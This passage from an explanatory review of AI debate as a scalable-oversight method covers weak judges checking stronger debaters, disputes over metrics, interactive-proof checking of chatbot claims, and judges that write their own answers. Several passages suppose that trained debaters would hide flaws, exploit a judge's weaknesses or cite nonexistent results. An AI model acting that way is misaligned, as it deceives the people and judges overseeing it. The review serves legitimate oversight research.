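| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 points (6.2 to 25.8) | 27.7% → 18.5% |
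| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 59.0% | 1.4 points (−0.9 to 3.7) | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | 52.0% | −0.2 points (−3.4 to 3.1) | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Macro-F1 is a score designed for cases where one verdict is right much more often than the other. It starts with a separate F1 score for each verdict:

F1 = 2 × correct uses of the verdict / (2 × correct uses of the verdict + all the judge's mistakes)

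Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". In the first pairing, under consultancy, the judge rightly approved about 702 of every 1,000 programs, rightly refused 103, wrongly approved 160 and wrongly refused 35. Its F1 was 1,404 / 1,599 = 0.88 for "correct" and 206 / 401 = 0.51 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 was about 0.70. With debate, wrong approvals fell to 87 and right refusals rose to about 176, which raised macro-F1 to 0.83.

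Accuracy in the same example rose by only about 7 points, from 80% to 88%. Macro-F1 rose twice as much because it gives refusals, where the judge did worst, the same weight as the far more numerous approvals. The improvement is still substantial, since the share of wrong programs the judge approved fell from about six in ten under consultancy to one in three under debate.

In the three pairings where debate helped, wrong approvals fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while wrong refusals changed by less than 2 points. A consultant's explanation makes judges more willing to approve whatever the consultant defends. A critic can point to an input that makes the program fail, or to a grid that the proposed rule doesn't fit.

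### When the critic helps

According to Elasky and colleagues, a gain requires a critic that is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checks the critic's objection instead of summarising it. In the three successful pairings, judges did some checking themselves in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% under full debate. With a critic present, it tended to repeat the two sides' claims. These figures come from a language model that read the transcripts, and no person checked its readings for consistency.

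Rebuttals did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, its verdicts matched those after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairings. For the larger Qwen pairing, the version without rebuttals cost about 2 cents per problem and the full debate about 6. Arnesen and colleagues also found no benefit from a second round. Both results concern accuracy, and rebuttals might still be useful for training debaters.

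The judge had only two verdicts and couldn't abstain, so the size of debate's gain over consultancy also depended on how the judge handled doubt. The original prompt told it to lean towards "correct" when in doubt, to reject a program only if it could name an input that made the program fail, to distrust the proposer's defence, and to work through an example itself. Removing these instructions raised macro-F1 under consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77 and barely changed it under debate, so the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate.

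The gain also shrank when the researchers replaced that judge with a model as strong as the debaters. It fell to 3.3 points with the original prompt and to 1.9 points with the simpler one, and the 1.9-point gain was not statistically significant. Debate scores hardly changed, and the gain shrank because the stronger judge needed less help to spot a bad program.

Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so they describe their two conditions as a well-supported hypothesis within their experiments rather than a general law. Two of the three successes were on puzzles and both failures were on programs, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the pattern.

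### The dispute over the metric

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) presented *When does debate help a weak judge?* on a forum and later rewrote it to include mathematics. Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings. For gpt-oss on mathematics, however, the judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 when it read only the solution. In that pairing, debate avoided the harm that the consultant's speeches did, but it was no better than having no speeches.

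A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours judges who use both verdicts about equally. If half of all solutions are correct, a judge that decides at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 when it approves half of them, but about 0.4 when it approves 90%. Because consultancy makes judges approve more solutions, debate could score higher without helping judges tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

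Elasky and colleagues accepted the point and tested how much it mattered. In the larger Qwen pairing on programs, the judge approved 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those approval rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, about 1 point apart, while the observed difference was 14 points. They also calculated Youden's J, the share of correct solutions approved minus the share of wrong solutions approved. It is zero for any random judge, however many solutions the judge approves, and it was higher after debate in all five successful pairings.

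Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points in the larger Qwen pairing on programs, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of the reported gains than on their existence.

The commenter also complained that the protocol isn't adversarial, and so amounts to a grader with some extra help. Scalable oversight has to work against a model that is trying to win, and a critic that is free to agree doesn't test this. The researchers agreed that their debates were not adversarial and said they wanted to train models in both adversarial and non-adversarial games.

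Their post also reports the judge's recall, meaning the share of a given kind of solution that it labels correctly. For the larger Qwen pairing on programs, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions that mislead a critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but the post still concludes that the judges were probably just endorsing the critic much of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking in the transcript review, although a judge can appear to check an argument and still accept its wrong conclusion.

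### What happens after a rejection

During training, the judge can reject an answer without supplying a replacement. If it rejects Alaska, Alice gets a low reward and becomes less likely to propose it again. Elasky and colleagues argue that wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections, because a wrong approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward the model deserved.

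The reward for the critic matters too. Under the rule that the researchers plan to use, the debaters receive opposite rewards when they disagree. When they agree, neither receives anything, unless the answer is wrong, in which case both lose. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1 and the judge is always right. If the critic thinks that a solution has probability p of being correct, then

- agreeing is worth −(1 − p);
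- disagreeing is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

Agreeing is better only when p is above two thirds. A critic that gives a solution a 60% chance of being right does better by attacking it. This discourages critics from agreeing by default, but it also produces objections that the critic rates as probably wrong, and the judge must be able to dismiss them.

With the larger Qwen pairing, a user who kept only the programs the judge approved would have one for about 79% of the problems, and about 89% of those programs would work. The judge would refuse the programs for the other 21%, leaving the user without an answer, although roughly one in six of those programs was correct. Without a judge, the user would have a program for every problem, and 74% would work.

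The user could ask for another proposal after each refusal, but this gives wrong answers more chances. Suppose the proposer can't solve a certain problem and the judge approves each wrong attempt with probability one third. If those approvals are independent, the chance that at least one of five wrong attempts gets through is

1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87%

A judge that is fairly reliable on one proposal can therefore be very unreliable when a user keeps asking until it approves something.

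Some rejections show a fault in the question. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that judges approved 90% of the wrong programs after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to faulty tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates with both ends included. For 1 to 10 January, that means ten values, which both debaters' programs returned. The judge approved, but the hidden test required nine. When the researchers had language models review all 1,140 tasks, 57% had at least one flaw, and the most common was a description with more than one reasonable reading. To report that a question is ambiguous, a judge needs an option beyond "correct" and "incorrect", such as abstaining with a stated reason.

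### Accepting or refusing one model's answer

People who consult a single chatbot also have to accept or reject its answer, usually without a critic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out conditions under which they can limit how often they accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. The person asks the chatbot for details that support a fixed claim, then checks them. They accept the claim once enough checks have passed, and reject it if any check fails or the permitted number of rounds runs out first.

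Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, then in each round draws one at random and checks it against the original records. If there are four requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a check misses the problem with probability at most 3/4. The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 4/3. To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, the organiser accepts the schedule only when the evidence reaches 1/0.05 = 20, which takes 11 passed checks.

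The first theorem guarantees that limit whatever the model replies, even if it adapts its replies to the earlier questions. It also allows for mistakes by the person. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, and a correct check passes a false claim with probability at most q, the chance of a false pass is at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The second theorem guarantees that a true claim is accepted with at least the probability that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round. If the model's answers are always adequate, an organiser who is right 99% of the time still needs 11 passes and will accept a good schedule with probability at least 0.99¹¹, about 90%. One who is right 90% of the time needs 12 passes, and the guarantee falls to 0.9¹², about 28%. Adding checks to catch more false claims also increases the risk of rejecting a true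 one.

The method is impractical for long lists of requirements. With 100 requirements, 90% reliability and the same 5% limit, the organiser would need more than 300 passed checks. Someone with time for only 20 would have to reject every schedule, even the good ones. The method works better when each check covers a lot. In one example, a person verifies the product of two matrices with five quick randomised tests, each of which misses an error at most half the time. Under the assumed rates of human error, the limit on false acceptance is 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for doing the whole multiplication by hand.

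A rejection under this protocol can therefore mean that a check failed or only that time ran out. The person has not shown that the claim is false in either case. Because the verdict covers both "incorrect" and "undecided", a user also needs to see the reason for it to know which applies.

The guarantee covers one review of one claim, and a revised answer starts a new review. If the model submitted ten bad schedules in turn, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one was accepted could reach 40%. The organiser could keep that chance below 5% by allowing only a 0.5% chance per review, but each review would then require 19 passed checks instead of 11.

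Nobody has yet tested the protocol with people. In simulations, a second language model acted as the verifier but did not apply the formal threshold. How well its refusals distinguished wrong answers from right ones varied with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to 198 difficult science questions. The answers it accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, and the others were right 51.1% of the time. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the same verifier accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and 25% of the right ones.

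## Is a judge more accurate when it can give its own answer?

If the debaters answer "Alaska" and "Bali", a judge that rejects both could answer "Hawaii" instead. This helps when both debaters are wrong, but it also lets the judge replace a correct answer with its own mistake. The most direct test would show the same judge the same debates twice, once requiring it to choose a debater's answer and once allowing any answer. No published experiment appears to have done this. The 2018 handwritten-digit experiment varied the judge's options, but it also varied whether the lying debater had to commit to an answer.

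The closest evidence comes from systems without trained debaters, in which a model reads several proposed answers and then writes a final one.

### The trade-off

Under a forced choice, overall accuracy is c × s, the correct-candidate rate times the judge's accuracy when a correct candidate is present. Call a judge that may give any answer a free judge. Its accuracy is

c × s′ + (1 − c) × r

Here s′ is the free judge's accuracy when a correct candidate is present. It is lower than s if the judge sometimes overrides a correct candidate. The rescue rate, r, is how often the judge finds the right answer when both debaters miss it.

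Suppose that s is 0.88 and s′ is 0.84.

| c | r | Forced choice | Free judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792 | 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.766 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.528 | 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.584 |

Over 1,000 questions, the free judge in the first row loses 36 correct answers and gains 10. In the second row it loses 24 and gains 80.

The free judge does better when r exceeds c(s − s′)/(1 − c). With these values of s and s′, that threshold is 36% when c is 0.9 and 6% when c is 0.6. Good debaters therefore make a free judge harder to justify, because they leave fewer questions where neither debater has the correct answer. Those questions are also probably difficult, which lowers r.

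A judge that works out its own answer may discover that the candidate it was about to pick is wrong and the other one is right. If this happens often enough, s′ will be higher than s, and the free judge will do better at any value of c.

### How many failures can a weak judge rescue?

In the puzzle experiments of Elasky and colleagues, one judge solved 12.5% of the puzzles when it worked alone, and the debater it judged solved 62.5%. The debater therefore failed on 37.5%. Even if every puzzle that the judge could solve were among those failures, the rescue rate would be at most

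0.125 / 0.375 = 1/3

That best case is unlikely, because it requires the judge to fail on every puzzle the debater solved. If the two models' successes were independent, the judge would correct 12.5% of the debater's failures, or about 5% of all puzzles. If the judge could solve only puzzles that the debater also solved, it would correct none.

If successes are independent, letting the judge give its own answer would be more accurate than making it choose a debater's answer only if s′ were less than 7.5 percentage points below s. The judge's own answers are wrong on seven puzzles out of eight, so it would have to use them very selectively.

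The bound is looser for stronger judges. In the other puzzle pairing, the judge solved 28.8% of the puzzles and the debater 60.5%, so the judge could have solved up to 73% of the puzzles the debater failed. On programming problems, the judges' solve rates were higher than the debaters' failure rates, so the bound allows for the judges solving every problem the debaters failed.

All these limits assume that the judge solves no more puzzles after reading a debate than it does alone. A critic that explains why a proposed rule fails might help the judge find the right rule, which would raise r. Reading wrong answers might lower r.

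### When a weaker model overrules a stronger one

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) studied what happens when a second source of answers overrules the first. They gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open models, sampled 16 responses to each question and took the most common answer. They then sampled eight more responses and replaced that answer if at least k of the eight agreed on a different one.

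They call a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. The change in accuracy is

(rescues − regressions) / number of questions

When the original answer was wrong, the 16 responses included the correct one only 43% of the time, so choosing better among them could not have corrected the other errors.

The results depended on where the eight new responses came from. When the same model supplied them, they rarely replaced its first answer. When the model wrote programs and the researchers ran them, requiring five of the eight outputs to match gave 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six gave 2.59 rescues and no regressions.

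When a different, more accurate model acted as the helper, rescues outnumbered regressions at every threshold. A less accurate helper is closer to a weak judge overruling a strong debater. With such helpers, regressions outnumbered rescues when five or six matching responses were enough for an override. Requiring seven or eight reversed this but made overrides rare. The overall effect of weaker helpers ranged from a loss of 1.19 percentage points to a gain of 0.52, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

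Ma and Zhang found no evidence that any combination of a model and a helper beat the stronger model working alone. If a judge is good enough to correct the debaters reliably, the user may do better asking the judge directly. But the helpers had not read the original solutions, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done with arguments to compare.

### Writing an answer after reading the candidates

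*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the missing debate experiment. It used a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 60 problems from two mathematics competitions. For each problem, the model read four candidate solutions and wrote a final answer, which could differ from all four. For comparison, the same model solved each problem again without seeing any candidates. Farmanfarmaian also recorded the most common of the four answers.

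| Correct candidates among the four | New answer after reading them | Fresh attempt | Most common candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

In the first row, any method that had to pick a candidate would score zero, so the free answer's entire 15.5% is an improvement. But the model would have done better without reading the candidates. A judge's solve rate when it works alone may therefore overstate how many of the debaters' failures it can correct.

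When at least two candidate answers were correct, taking the most common answer scored 7.3 percentage points higher than writing a new one, but the difference was not statistically significant. When only one was correct, writing a new answer did far better, because a single correct answer rarely wins a vote against three others.

Voting is a poor substitute for a judge that must pick one of the given answers, because voting ignores the reasoning. The experiment did not include a model that read all four solutions and had to pick one, so it can't show how much the freedom to write a new answer contributed. The sample was also small. The result for sets with no correct candidate depended on only about 20 problems and was narrowly significant after statistical correction.

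One possible reason for the harm is that the model copied the answers it saw. When all the candidates were wrong and the model's answer was wrong too, that answer matched a candidate 84.5% of the time on one competition and 89.2% on the other. Wrong answers from fresh attempts also matched a candidate 37.1% and 50.6% of the time, because some mistakes are common even when a model hasn't seen them.

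Farmanfarmaian then changed the stated final answers but left the rest of each solution unchanged. The model became 6.8 percentage points more likely to give the substituted wrong answer. But hiding the stated answers did not make it more accurate, so copying does not fully explain the loss of accuracy.

Even candidate solutions to different problems lowered the model's accuracy, by 16.4 points compared with a fresh attempt, and 104 of the 192 wrong outputs repeated an answer to one of those other problems. The model also wrote much less after reading candidates. It averaged 1,737 tokens when all four candidates were wrong, compared with 8,310 for a fresh attempt, which suggests that it worked out less for itself.

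A judge could avoid this influence by attempting the question before it reads the debate. It would then have to choose between its own answer and a debater's.

Reading wrong candidate solutions can help a model when each contains a different part of the right one. In a task built to test this, the answer was the sum of two numbers, and two wrong candidates each supplied one of them. The model found the sum 76.7% of the time after reading the candidates and never without them. A judge in a vacation debate could do something similar if Alice established that the traveller wants warm weather and Bob established that the trip must stay within the United States.

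### Systems in which a judge writes the answer

Researchers also use "debate" for systems in which several models discuss a question to produce a better answer, usually called multi-agent debate. The models generally follow prompts and receive no training reward for winning. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that most designs settle the result by voting, which researchers tend to choose by convention without comparing the alternatives.

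*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) introduced an early debate system with a judge. Two models argue, and after each round a third model, the judge, decides whether they have reached a correct solution. The debate ends if they have. If they reach the round limit without one, the judge extracts a final answer from the whole discussion.

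In one example, the question is how many full turns a circle makes when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The first debater says three. The second points out that the trip around the larger circle adds another turn, and the judge accepts the correct answer, four.

The judge is instructed to decide which side is correct, but it writes its final answer as free text, and the extraction step doesn't rule out a third answer. On 200 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with a vote over several attempts and 37.0% with this form of debate. These scores are for the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of letting the judge give its own answer.

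Adding a judge can help in other settings too. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a judge did better than a majority vote when the agents still disagreed after the last round. *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026) found that adding a judge to debates about contracts improved accuracy in all three setups where every role used the same model. Both experiments compare having a judge with having none.

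Recent systems differ in whether the judge can give its own answer. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), the judge must select one agent's answer. In *iMAD* (2025), the judge fills in separate fields for the side it supports and its own answer, which may be any of the question's options. It could therefore support one debater and still choose an option that neither debater defended.

*The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model to read several solutions and write the final one, in order to recover correct answers that a majority vote would discard.

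Some systems for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also let judges give new answers. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), three judges read the candidate solutions, and each ranks two answers. A judge may build a new grid from parts of several flawed candidates. It writes the grid directly, not a program that produces it, so the system can't check the new answer by running code, and a small mistake can make it wrong.

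The scoring rule limits how much a single judge can influence the result by proposing a new grid. Each first choice earns two points and each second choice earns one, and the system submits the two grids with the most points. A new grid that only one judge proposes can earn at most two points, while a candidate that all three judges rank second earns three.

### How often the answer comes from no agent

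If a judge restricted to the debaters' answers always picks a correct one when there is one, a judge that can give its own answer can do better only by giving a correct answer that no debater proposed. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) measures how often this happens on 500 competition mathematics problems. A model writes eight solutions, then reads them and writes a new one. On about 1% of the problems, the new answer was correct although all eight earlier answers were wrong.

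Most of the improvement came from questions where at least one of the eight sampled answers was already correct. With one Qwen model, the written answer differed from the majority answer on 4.8% of questions and was right in 86.3% of those cases, so it corrected the majority on about 4.1% of all questions. Since only about 1% of questions had no correct sample, roughly three quarters of the corrections used an answer that was already among the eight. A judge restricted to the eight answers could in principle have made those corrections too.

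New answers were more common in Farmanfarmaian's experiment because he built sets with no correct candidate. His figures imply that a little over a quarter of the outputs on those sets were new answers, and that somewhat more than half of the new answers were right. These estimates are rough because he averaged accuracy by problem but counted matching answers separately.

When models are asked to combine several solutions into a new answer, they often just copy one of them, according to a finding by Qi and colleagues cited in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026). That paper therefore trains a model only to select. This also simplifies training, because developers can check every candidate in advance instead of checking each new answer as the model writes it.

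### Why cooperative agents are a poor guide

In most of these systems, agents give wrong answers by mistake. They have no reason to hide a flaw or to choose an argument because it exploits a particular judge's weakness. Training debaters to win gives them a reason to do both, so it could change every quantity in the accuracy formula except perhaps the correct-candidate rate.

Cooperative agents are also more likely to volunteer a third answer. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns each model an answer to defend but also instructs it to look for errors on either side, adopt valid points and move towards the best-supported conclusion. Under such instructions, Alice should mention Hawaii if she thinks of it. If training had rewarded her only for defeating Bob, she would mention it only when it helped her win. A rescue rate measured with cooperative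 agents could therefore be too high for debaters trained to win.

The judge may also override more correct answers. In the example with c = 0.6, the free judge scored 0.584 and the forced choice 0.528. If Bob learns to cast doubt on correct answers, and this lowers s′ from 0.84 to 0.74 while s stays at 0.88, the free judge's accuracy falls to 0.524, slightly below the forced choice. Trained debaters would probably lower s as well, so only an experiment with them could show which judge loses more accuracy.

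Some judge instructions already account for these tactics. One prompt from Kenton and colleagues' 2026 work on debate training instructs the judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject a solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it. It also warns that Alice may cite results that do not exist. The judge rules only on Alice's original answer, so she gains nothing by correcting it later, though such a correction would usually be welcome in a cooperative system.

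Theorems about cooperative agents have a similar limit. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove that discussion beats an initial majority vote, but they assume that at least one agent starts with the correct understanding of the task and that the agents' responses are independent once that understanding is fixed. The agents discuss until they all agree or reach a round limit, and then the majority decides. Discussion did not always help in the experiments. On one set of reasoning tasks, a Llama model scored 81.8% with a majority vote and 74.0% with discussion.

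### When every option is wrong

When both candidate answers are wrong, a judge usually has to notice this before it can correct them. *GRACE* (2026), a system that answers questions about data tables, tests this directly. Several agents propose answers, a selector picks one, and a separate check called a guardrail can reject them all and make the system try again.

The test covered 263 sets of candidates. When a correct candidate was present, the system chose one 86.3% of the time. When all the candidates were wrong, it rejected them only 10.2% of the time. These percentages and the reported totals give the following counts.

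| Candidates | Chose a correct answer | Chose a wrong answer | Rejected all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct | 176 | 17 | 11 | 204 |
| None correct | 0 | 53 | 6 | 59 |

The guardrail rejected 17 sets of candidate answers, 11 of which contained a correct answer. If a judge rejected candidates in the same way and wrote its own answer only after a rejection, it could correctly answer at most 10.2% of the questions on which all the candidates were wrong, even if every answer it wrote was correct. It would have six chances to do this, and in the other 11 rejections it would discard a correct candidate and might replace it with a wrong answer.

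A model may be more willing to reject the available answers if the prompt explicitly allows it to. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o often picked one of the two sides on questions where people disagree if it had no explicit neutral option. They therefore allowed a neutral answer or a tie in their main experiments.

### How the judging format affects neutrality

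Radharapu and colleagues collected ten sets of questions, each with two defensible answers. The topics included moral dilemmas, cultural norms, matters of taste and unsolved scientific questions. They compared four ways of using the same model:

- answering the question directly;
- comparing a short case for each side and choosing one or calling a tie;
- scoring each case separately from 0 to 10, where equal scores counted as neutral;
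- reading a three-round debate and choosing a winner or calling a tie.

Models were generally most neutral when they answered directly. The difference was especially large for unsolved questions such as "Are there parallel universes?", where a neutral answer is easy to defend. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of neutral verdicts on these questions, compared with answering directly.

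| Model | Comparing two cases | Scoring cases separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −92 | −56 | −85 |
| GPT-4o | −78 | −62 | −52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −87 | −47 | −59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −95 | −67 | −28 |
| Mistral 7B | −89 | −72 | −58 |

The pattern did not hold on questions about which of two explanations better fits a short story. Both Llama models were neutral more often after a debate than when they answered directly, the smaller one by 49 percentage points.

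Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since answering a question about parallel universes directly is a different task from choosing the better of two responses. A model can prefer Alice's reasoning without concluding that she has settled the question. Bowman's rule that judges may stay at 50–50 is meant to separate these two judgments.

The length of the arguments also mattered. When the researchers replaced them with single words such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both sides very low scores and became extremely neutral, apparently because it had too little reasoning to compare.

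These questions have no agreed answer, so the experiment can't show whether neutrality makes a judge more accurate. Radharapu and colleagues also note that neutrality isn't always desirable, since developers may want a model to take a position on some disputed questions. All five models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The choice of judge affected the rate of ties far more than the choice of debaters did. Given the same option to decline, Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever of the five models had argued.
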